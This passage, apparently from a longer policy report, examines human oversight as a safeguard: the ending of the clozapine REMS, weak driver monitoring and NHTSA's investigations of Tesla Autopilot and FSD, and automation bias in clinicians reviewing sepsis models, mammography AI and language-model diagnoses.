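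Randomised trials could answer some of these questions, at least for individual parts of a programme. *Mifepristone study highlights need for more transparency, data collection*, from the regulatory professionals' society RAPS, describes a randomised trial of the agreement form that patients must sign before taking the abortion drug mifepristone. Patients who read and signed the form before a knowledge test did no better than those who took the test first. The form did not seem to add to patients' knowledge, though it may serve other purposes.

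Despite the weak evidence, the FDA now mostly uses the strictest kind of programme. In May 2023, 59 of the 63 drugs or drug classes with a REMS had such controls, according to *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs*. This is partly because the agency dropped many leaflet-only programmes from 2011.

### Ending the clozapine programme

Clozapine is the only drug with FDA approval for schizophrenia that has not responded to other treatments. It can also destroy so many white blood cells that an ordinary infection becomes fatal. *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing* (Preusch, Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17 patients in Finland developed this condition within six months after the drug was introduced there in 1975, and eight died. Several countries withdrew it. The United States approved it in 1989 with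 compulsory blood monitoring, which later became a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS).

Under the REMS, certified doctors and pharmacies had to register each patient, and the pharmacy needed a recent blood count before dispensing. Patients had their blood tested every week for six months, every two weeks for six more, and then monthly for as long as they took the drug, which meant about 39 tests in the first year. Unlike a pregnancy test in iPLEDGE, a blood count can show the harm itself early, so doctors can stop the drug before an infection sets in.

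But *Discontinuation of the Clozapine Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* explains that the danger is highest in the first month of treatment and minimal after a year, and that a large study found no added risk when patients in later years had blood tests every three months instead of monthly. Someone who had taken clozapine safely for ten years could still lose access to it because of a missing blood result.

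At a joint meeting in November 2024, doctors, patients and carers told the FDA's advisers about delays that had led to worse symptoms, hospital stays and, in some cases, suicide attempts. The advisers voted 14 to 1 to end the programme, according to *Clozapine and Regulatory Inertia*. Such testimony shows that serious harm occurred, but not how often.

The greatest harm may be to people who never start treatment. Preusch and colleagues cite estimates that 20% to 30% of people with schizophrenia might benefit from clozapine, but prescribing rates in the United States generally stay below 10%. A registry cannot measure this harm because it lists only people who receive the drug. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 10,000 people need a drug like clozapine, and that compulsory checks save one life for every 1,000 people treated. If the paperwork deters 2,000 people and going untreated kills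 five in every 1,000 of them, the programme saves eight lives among those treated but causes ten deaths among the others, which the registry would not record.

In a national survey reported in *Physician Experiences With and Perspectives on Clozapine Prescribing*, two-thirds of responding physicians who prescribed clozapine thought the programme's advantages outweighed its disadvantages. This result leaves out doctors whom the paperwork had kept from prescribing the drug at all. But the paperwork can't explain all of the underuse, because prescribing among Medicare patients varied up to nine-fold between states under the same federal programme.

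On 24 February 2025 the FDA announced that it no longer expected doctors, pharmacies and patients to take part in the clozapine REMS, and on 13 June it formally ended the REMS. It still recommends the same blood tests, but pharmacies no longer need a result before dispensing, so testing now depends on doctors and patients. The FDA judged that the label's warnings were now sufficient, which is surprising after cisapride and troglitazone. This is more plausible for clozapine because its prescribers have had decades to make blood tests a habit, though that habit might weaken as new doctors start prescribing.

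Preusch and colleagues used the health records of 201,335 adults with schizophrenia or a related disorder to study what followed. New clozapine prescriptions averaged 9.86 per 10,000 person-months before March 2025 and 14.99 afterwards. The rate climbed to 26.45 by April 2026, without a sudden jump. The share of patients taking the drug rose only from about 6% to 7%.

The rate of new prescriptions rose even though their average number fell from 154 a month to 140, because the number of people in the records who could have started the drug fell faster, by about 40% judging by the averages. If the patients who remained were sicker or saw their doctors more often, the rate could have risen without any change in policy. The study had no comparison group, and Preusch and colleagues do not claim that ending the REMS caused the rise. They measured prescribing, not blood disorders, so the study can't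 show whether the change made treatment more dangerous.

A regulator that removes a safeguard therefore needs another way to track the effects. Ending the REMS also ended compulsory reporting of blood counts, which would have been an obvious source of data. The UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, kept more oversight when it dropped a rule that two prescribers must agree before anyone under 18 starts isotretinoin. Its notice *Isotretinoin* replaces the rule with a revised consent form and an audit of prescribing that dermatologists are to begin in 2026.

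### Where medicines differ from AI systems

Restricted distribution works partly because a medicine runs out and the patient has to return for more, which allows another check each time. An AI developer can check requests to a model it hosts, but people can keep using a copied answer or a published model without returning to the developer.

Doctors and pharmacists, who do not work for the manufacturer, also control access to medicines. The state can revoke their licences, and a REMS only adds to their existing duties. A developer offering vetted access to an AI model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, has to decide whom to trust and build most of the checks itself. Medical software supervised by a licensed clinician is closer to the arrangement for medicines.

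Each prescription is for an identified patient, and a laboratory test can establish a relevant fact about that patient without relying on what she says. An AI developer may know which organisation holds an account but not who is using it, and no test can establish whether someone asking about a software flaw intends to repair it or exploit it.

The harm from a medicine falls mostly on the patient or her pregnancy, so most patients want the precautions to work, whereas someone misusing an AI model gains by defeating them. Opioids are a closer parallel, because some people seek them for misuse and others may take tablets meant for someone else. The FDA could not determine whether its programme for long-acting opioids reduced these harms.

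## The attentive driver as safeguard in driver assistance

Most drivers, like most patients, want the precautions to work, but supervising a partly automated car is harder than taking a monthly test. Partial driving automation steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road the whole time the system is on and take over when it makes a mistake. Engineers call this Level 2, on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere).

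Manufacturers depend on the driver because road tests cannot cover every situation. The United States has roughly one road death per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need about 300 million test miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that its system's death rate is no higher. A hundred test cars averaging 25 miles an hour day and night would take nearly 14 years to cover that distance, and a major software update could make the result obsolete.

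US regulators do not approve driver-assistance systems before sale. They mostly monitor vehicles in use, investigate incidents and require recalls when they find defects (Digital Trends, *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, 2026).

### Why attention fades

Drivers stay alert with a poor driver-assistance system because they have to correct it often. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would correct a system 1,200 times a year if it made a mistake every 10 miles, but only about once if it made one every 10,000 miles. With the better system, almost every look at the road confirms that nothing is wrong, so looking starts to seem unnecessary and the driver becomes less vigilant. Researchers call this automation complacency.

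A driver's loss of attention can cancel out some or all of the benefit of a better system. Suppose a system makes 100 dangerous errors per million miles and the driver misses 1% of them, which gives one crash. If an improved version makes only 10 errors but the driver now misses 10%, there is still one crash. These numbers are invented, and a real improvement might outweigh the loss of attention. But a manufacturer can't assume that the driver will catch the same share of errors after each update.

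The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US car insurers, has studied how drivers' attention changes with experience. In a 2020 study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 20 volunteers each drove a borrowed car for a month, and half of them had a Volvo with partial automation. By the end of the month, the Volvo drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement while using the system, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

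A 2024 IIHS study followed 14 people who drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders to pay attention, about one every three miles. About half of the reminders came when the driver had a hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Over time, the drivers learned to respond before the warnings escalated. They also did things unrelated to driving more often just before and after a reminder.

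Both samples were small, and the volunteers knew that researchers were recording them, which probably made them more careful. The Tesla result suggests that drivers can learn from reminders to satisfy the sensor without watching the road. Neither study was large enough to show how many crashes this causes.

### How cars check on the driver

The oldest common check on a driver's attention is a sensor that measures the small turning force of a hand on the steering wheel. It's cheap and works in the dark, but it can't detect where the driver is looking. A driver can hold the wheel while reading a message, and some people have hung weights on the wheel to imitate a hand.

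A camera facing the driver can track the head and eyes, which is closer to measuring attention, but it does not always work. According to Digital Trends, Tesla's manual says that camera monitoring does not activate in poor light, when something covers the camera, or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. In July 2026 someone filmed a driver in large sunglasses who appeared to be asleep at about 100 km/h in British Columbia, with two children in the car. Owners have also reportedly fooled the camera with dolls' heads. Even a perfect eye tracker would fail to detect that a driver looking at the road was thinking about something else.

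When the sensors detect inattention, most systems show a message, then add a sound or vibration. If the driver still does not respond, the car may slow down or switch the system off. A lockout then prevents the driver from using the system again for the rest of the trip or longer. The warnings are meant to restore the driver's attention in time to act, while a lockout gives drivers a reason to stay attentive.

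Manufacturers can also limit where the system works, for example to mapped freeways with no pedestrians or crossing traffic. This protects people without needing anything from the driver, so it ranks higher than a warning in the hierarchy of hazard controls. The restriction also makes the product less useful, and freeways still have stopped vehicles and roadworks.

In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems. It rated one, in a Lexus, "acceptable", two "marginal" and 11 "poor", including Tesla's Autopilot and its more advanced Full Self-Driving (FSD). For a good rating, a system had to monitor both the driver's gaze and hands, escalate its warnings quickly, and lock out drivers who ignored them. It also had to be designed so that it could not work if the driver's seat belt was unfastened or automatic emergency braking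 was off. The ratings show that weak supervision was common across the industry, though they measured design against IIHS's own criteria rather than crashes, and software has changed since.

### The Autopilot investigation

In August 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating 11 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit vehicles at emergency scenes. Fortune (2022) reported that by June 2022 NHTSA had found 16 crashes into emergency vehicles and trucks with warning signs, resulting in 15 injuries and one death. The agency then widened the investigation to examine whether Autopilot made drivers worse at supervising it.

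NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. It set aside 489 of them for reasons such as missing data, another driver's fault or Autopilot not being in use. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the remaining 467 into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to react to. In 145, the car left the road in low-traction conditions such as rain. In the other 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering. NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes, with 14 deaths, in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part.

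Investigators could estimate how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that it was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these, including 19 with ten seconds or more. At 70 miles an hour, a car covers about 156 metres in five seconds, and a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, can stop in about 117 metres. Yet in 82% of the 135 crashes with braking data, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

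The drivers had met Tesla's monitoring requirements at the time, so Autopilot had allowed a level of attention too low to prevent these crashes. Faster warnings would have helped in some cases but not all. In 50 of the 109 crashes, the hazard was visible for less than five seconds. If a driver looked away just as it appeared, a reminder after five seconds would have come too late.

Other design choices made supervision harder. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, whereas the competing systems that NHTSA tested resumed steering by themselves. NHTSA thought this could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. It also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control, and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak monitoring with few restrictions on how drivers could use the system.

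NHTSA's Autopilot investigation is strong evidence of how the crashes happened but weak evidence of how often driver supervision fails. Crash files leave out drivers who braked in time, and people driving without automation also crash because they are not looking at the road. To measure the added risk from Autopilot, NHTSA would need data on comparable drivers and miles without it.

### The recall and whether it worked

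Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but agreed to a voluntary recall in December 2023, covering 2,031,220 cars. The remedy was a software update sent over the air. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes its five parts:

- an optional way to switch on Autopilot with one pull of a lever, after which overriding the steering also turns off cruise control, so the car slows and the driver notices
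- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways
- closer monitoring just after the driver turns Autopilot on
- a one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether a cabin camera is available
- larger warnings, placed higher on the screen in two models.

Tesla's Autopilot update left the driver as the main protection against the system's mistakes. For instance, it tightened driver checks away from highways but did not stop people from using Autopilot there. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* that Tesla had tried to do "the least possible remedy".

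By January 2026, 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8%, had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This high completion rate shows only that the cars received the update, not that it worked. NHTSA closed its original investigation on 25 April 2024 and, already aware of 20 crashes in cars with the new software, opened another that day into whether the remedy worked.

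| Type of crash | Before the recall | With the remedy installed |
|---|---|---|
| Front of car hit something in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Left the road in low traction | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Left the road after accidental steering override | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |
| Total | 467 | 20 |

The mix of crashes hardly changed, but 20 cases are too few to show much, and a remedy that reduced all three types equally would also leave the mix unchanged. The monthly count seems more encouraging. NHTSA had attributed 216 crashes to these types in the year to August 2023, or 18 a month, compared with 20 in about four and a half months after the recall, or between four and five a month. But the later count was preliminary, cars received the update at different times, and some crash reports arrive months late. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot on, separated by whether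 the car had the remedy.

NHTSA's tests gave more direct reasons to doubt the remedy. With the cabin camera covered, testers found no difference in when warnings began under the old and new software. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) also objects that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Testers could change the one-pull setting while driving. If one owner in ten turned the setting on, it could prevent only about a tenth of the crashes it was meant to address, assuming those owners were typical.

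Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the checks that follow activation. The change may have been reasonable, but an update can weaken a software safeguard as easily as strengthen it, so the changed version needs its own test, as OpenAI's session monitor did. Digital Trends' October 2026 timeline lists the remedy inquiry without an outcome, two and a half years after it began.

### Full Self-Driving and the time to intervene

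FSD is a Level 2 system like Autopilot, but it handles more of the journey, including junctions and city streets, so findings about Autopilot do not automatically apply to it. The investigations of FSD also raise the concern that even an attentive driver may not get enough time or information to intervene.

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.88 million cars, after 58 reports of traffic violations involving 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes cars that went through red lights, sometimes after stopping completely, or entered lanes of oncoming traffic. Some of the cars gave the driver little warning. Two cars approaching each other, each travelling at 45 miles an hour, close a gap of about 80 metres in two seconds. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the cars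 have already closed about 60 of those metres.

Monitoring in use helped with one fault. Several incidents had happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since taken action there. But finding such patterns is slow. In January 2026, Tesla still had 8,313 records to review by hand for this investigation (NHTSA, 2026).

Another investigation concerns how FSD handles glare, fog and airborne dust. FSD relies on cameras alone and is supposed to warn the driver when the cameras can no longer see well enough. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. It covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect the poor visibility or warned the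 driver only immediately before impact.

The driver is a weaker backup in glare and fog, which also impair human vision, so driver and system failures are correlated. A driver might still notice the glare and slow down, but has less reason to if they believe the system is working properly. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2026) says the circumstances suggest that drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they needed to intervene.

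Tesla began developing a better detection system in June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, by Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also believes that limits in Tesla's data may have led the company to report too few crashes. Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026) lists a separate federal audit that is examining reports Tesla submitted months after crashes, although the rules generally required them within one to five days.

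NHTSA has closed an investigation of Tesla's "Actually Smart Summon", which lets owners move their cars around car parks with a phone while supervising from outside. Some cars hit gates, garage doors and other parked cars, but CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reports no known injuries, and Tesla had improved the software. Low speed limits the damage when supervision fails, so relying on a person is more reasonable in a car park than on a freeway.

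Digital Trends' October timeline lists no outcome for the visibility or traffic-violation investigations. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described more fatal crashes in which one of the two systems was reportedly on. Redactions in the federal records limit what outsiders can learn about these crashes. A system can be on without having caused the crash, so these reports don't by themselves show that the safeguards failed.

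### Whether assisted cars crash less often

Tesla's main reply is that its cars crash less often when the assistance is on. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one per 993,000 miles without it. Tesla has also told investors and the public that FSD is far safer than human driving. A June letter from the Office of Senator Markey (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, calls the analysis behind this claim "weak and misleading".

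The type of road can explain a large difference. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and drivers use Autopilot mostly on freeways. Suppose there is one crash per 4 million miles on freeways and one per 500,000 miles elsewhere, whether Autopilot is on or not. If freeways make up 95% of Autopilot miles but only 25% of other miles, the crash rates per million miles are

$$0.95 \times 0.25 + 0.05 \times 2 = 0.34 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.25 \times 0.25 + 0.75 \times 2 = 1.56$$

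Autopilot would appear more than four times safer even if it prevented no crashes. The shares are invented, but a fair comparison has to separate the types of road. It also has to account for weather and traffic, since drivers may turn the system off when conditions become difficult.

Comparisons with the average American driver are harder to interpret because Teslas are newer than the average car and have automatic emergency braking, and their owners may differ in age, income and driving habits. The definition of a crash matters too. Tesla generally counts crashes that trigger airbags or similar devices, but NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. Comparing Tesla's airbag crashes with all police-reported crashes would make Teslas seem about 5.6 times safer even if they crashed equally often. This problem matters less when Tesla compares its own cars with and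 without Autopilot, because the same definition applies to both.

Drivers sometimes take over just before impact, so researchers must decide when a crash counts as assisted. Tesla includes crashes in which Autopilot was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. NHTSA's remedy inquiry uses 30 seconds, which includes more crashes where the system created the danger but also more where it played no part.

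A better study would compare similar cars and drivers on the same roads, with and without the feature. IIHS and an affiliated institute came closer in 2024, using crash and insurance records for Nissan and BMW models, and found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes. Those results may not apply to Tesla's newer software, but they do show that a safety benefit cannot be assumed.

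An overall reduction in crashes would not show that a driver-assistance system monitors drivers well enough. If the system prevented 100 crashes but its drivers' inattention caused 30 others, stronger monitoring that cut the 30 to 10 would still be worth having.

### People outside the car

The driver chose the car, turned the system on, and could have read the instructions. Other people on the road did none of this, so the driver can't accept the condition of use on their behalf. In March 2023, a Tesla on Autopilot hit and seriously injured a child getting off a school bus in North Carolina. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the bus and the child in time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

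Emergency workers have also had little protection. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove past cones and flares into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators have not confirmed that FSD was in use.

Courts can make a manufacturer pay for such harm afterwards. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 Autopilot crash that killed a woman standing beside a parked car. A federal judge upheld the award of about $243 million in February 2026.

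## The reviewing clinician as safeguard for clinical AI

Clinicians who use AI, like drivers who supervise Autopilot, have to notice when the system is wrong. They usually have more than a few seconds, and they can examine the patient or the scan themselves. But a tool that works at one hospital may work badly at another, and a clinician who sees one patient at a time may not be able to tell.

### A sepsis model that missed most cases

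Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the risk is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before anyone had evaluated it independently.

Wong and others (2021) evaluated a sepsis-alert model across 38,455 hospitalisations. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the model caught only 33% of sepsis cases, that 12% of its alerts were correct, and that it raised no alert for 83% of patients without sepsis. These figures imply that about 66 of every 1,000 patients had sepsis. The model flagged about 22 of them and missed 44, and it also flagged about 159 patients without sepsis.

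Clinicians can dismiss the 159 false alarms, though checking them takes time and may lead staff to ignore alerts. The system doesn't help them with the 44 missed patients, because it gives them no alert to review.

A doctor is also unlikely to discover from experience how weak such a model is. If a doctor treats ten sepsis patients a year, a model that catches 33% of cases will catch at least five of them in about one year out of five. To measure the model's performance reliably, someone has to add up the results across many patients.

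### Why accuracy does not transfer

Other evaluations of the first version of Epic's sepsis model gave very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROC values from 0.47 to 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

One cause is that hospitals treat different patients. Suppose a model catches 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. If 7.1% of patients have sepsis, about 31% of its alerts will be correct. If only 2.2% have sepsis, about 12% will be correct, even though the model is equally good at telling patients with sepsis from those without it.

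Hospitals also differ in how they treat patients and record their care. The first version of Epic's sepsis model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often give antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the model may partly have been detecting their suspicions. Such a model can look accurate without giving doctors new information, and its accuracy may change at a hospital where doctors prescribe antibiotics earlier or more freely.

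Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version gave each piece of information a fixed weight, whereas hospitals train the second on their own past patients, using a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. To compare the health systems, they set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

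| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Risk score that triggers an alert | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. But the thresholds still differed widely between sites. At Michigan, the model missed 40% of cases at a threshold of 14, and it would have missed more at Emory's threshold of 37.

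The new version probably does best on infections that begin before the patient reaches hospital, which are easier to predict. It also gives no reliable score in the first hour if there is no blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the definition within that hour and without a count, so Wong and colleagues excluded them. Catching 60% of the remaining cases is equivalent to about 42% of all cases.

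False alarms also remained common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours lowers the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

The results may also overstate the model's performance. Wong and colleagues counted sepsis only when clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. This left out untreated cases, and alerts may have prompted some of the orders. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version arrived, so a large distortion is less likely. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

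Local training makes the model fit each hospital better, but each hospital then uses a slightly different model. The vendor's pre-release tests are therefore less informative about any one of them.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured automation bias, or excessive trust in a machine's answer, in 27 radiologists. They rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious the images looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

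| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

At these rates, 100 wrong suggestions would lead to about 80 wrong ratings by inexperienced radiologists and 55 by very experienced ones. These rates are probably lower in real practice. Sánchez points out that the share of wrong suggestions was far higher than in tools hospitals use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. Correct suggestions may also have helped the radiologists, which would widen the gap between the two columns.

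Experience may protect readers better in some tasks than in others. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that inexperienced readers called 63% of scans unremarkable without false AI marks and 23% with them. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable in both cases. Each group made only 30 such readings, so the difference between the tasks is uncertain.

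An AI system can also mislead readers by marking nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without it to 39% with it, so their failures were correlated with the AI's. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

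Language models give whole diagnoses, which are harder to check than a mark on an image. A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT. For half of them, the researchers planted serious errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three faulty cases, it averaged about 28 points on each.

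All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The training did not prevent the effect, and it is unknown whether it reduced the effect because the trial had no untrained group. NEJM Clinician notes that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the faulty advice may have been larger.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, tested a stronger remedy than training. In it, 72 AI-trained doctors received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. Those doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

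The case ratings came from three other language models, so the remedy added another automated check instead of relying on the doctor's vigilance alone. It may work less well outside the trial, because an error that researchers plant in one model's answer is probably easier for other models to detect than an error they all make.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult cases and doctors without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why, but some doctors may have rejected correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Clinician review can therefore remove correct answers as well as wrong ones.

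Reviewing clinicians may lose skill as they use AI. Sánchez also describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. When working without AI, they found at least one precancerous bowel growth in 28.4% of procedures before their centres introduced an AI detection tool and in 22.4% afterwards. A change in patients over those months could also explain the fall. If the loss of skill is real, clinicians' review becomes a weaker safeguard the longer a hospital relies on the tool.

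### How MASAI divided the work

The best evidence that clinicians and AI can work well together comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or AI-supported screening.

The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images for the radiologists to check.

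Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and reduced the number of readings by about 44%. If workload depends only on the number of readings, that reduction means about 12% of mammograms had a second reader. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, 1.5% of each group had a false positive.

A new screening method can detect more cancers without missing fewer dangerous ones, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, or within two years of the last one, after screening has missed them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit is just within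 the 20% increase the researchers had decided in advance to accept, so the AI method passed, but the trial does not show that it reduces interval cancers.

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, but part of that gain may not help patients. The rates correspond to roughly 74 more cancers found at screening with AI, but only 11 fewer interval cancers, per group of about 53,000 women. Some of the additional cancers might have been found safely at the next screening or never caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, and it tested one AI system in one country.

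Even so, MASAI's workflow provided more than an instruction to "review the output" does. It set in advance which cases needed a second reader and shifted radiologists' time towards them. A radiologist read every mammogram, so no woman was cleared on a low score alone. Radiologists could check the AI's marks by looking at those places on the image, whereas checking a language model's diagnosis may require nearly as much reasoning as making one. The trial also compared the combined performance of radiologists and AI with the existing service, including the cancers that both had missed.

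Automation bias may still have led radiologists to miss cancers that the AI did not mark, but the interval-cancer results suggest that any such misses did not make the programme much worse overall.

Another way to limit the bias is to hide the AI's result until the radiologists have reached their own conclusions. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, which used AI as a third reader alongside two radiologists who could not see its result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This keeps the first readings independent but, unlike MASAI, does not save the second radiologist's time.

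### US rules that rely on what happens in use

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that software for analysing medical images does not qualify. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), exempt software must also let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations.

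Under this law, the clinician's review replaces the regulator's. But the condition concerns what the software is meant to let clinicians do, not whether they do it. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, radiologists could see the whole mammogram and still usually gave the wrong rating when the suggested one was wrong.

FDA's 2022 guidance required a tool to offer several options to qualify for the exemption. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Issues Updated Guidance Loosening Regulatory Approach to Certain Digital Health Tools* describes this requirement as ostensibly a protection against automation bias. In January 2026, FDA relaxed the policy for tools that give a single recommendation when only one is "clinically appropriate", a phrase that Arnold & Porter say FDA did not define. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, add that FDA made the change without asking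 for public comment, which was unusual for a revision of this size.

A list of options is weak protection because a busy doctor can accept the first one, but it does prompt the doctor to compare them. A single recommendation removes that prompt, so if the software is wrong that only one option is appropriate, the doctor has to think of the others unaided.

For software that does need FDA review, the agency now lets makers agree on future changes with it in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks the maker to describe the planned changes, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they may have. If FDA accepts the plan, the maker can introduce those changes without a new application for each. Some other changes still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*,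 2025).

This is a sensible way to handle software that improves often, if the agreed tests measure what matters for patients. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on Norwegian data. The share of screen-detected cancers that received the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, while the share of interval cancers, which screening misses, stayed at about 45%. Under MASAI's rule, the update would send more screen-detected cancers to two readers, but no more interval cancers. A test that used only screen-detected cancers would overstate the update's usefulness.

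A change plan also covers only changes to the software. Even if the software stays the same, its accuracy may fall when a hospital's patients, laboratory or prescribing habits change.

FDA may go further for devices built on generative AI. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper on how to regulate them. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards. It is considering this because nobody can test every question that a doctor or patient might ask such a device.

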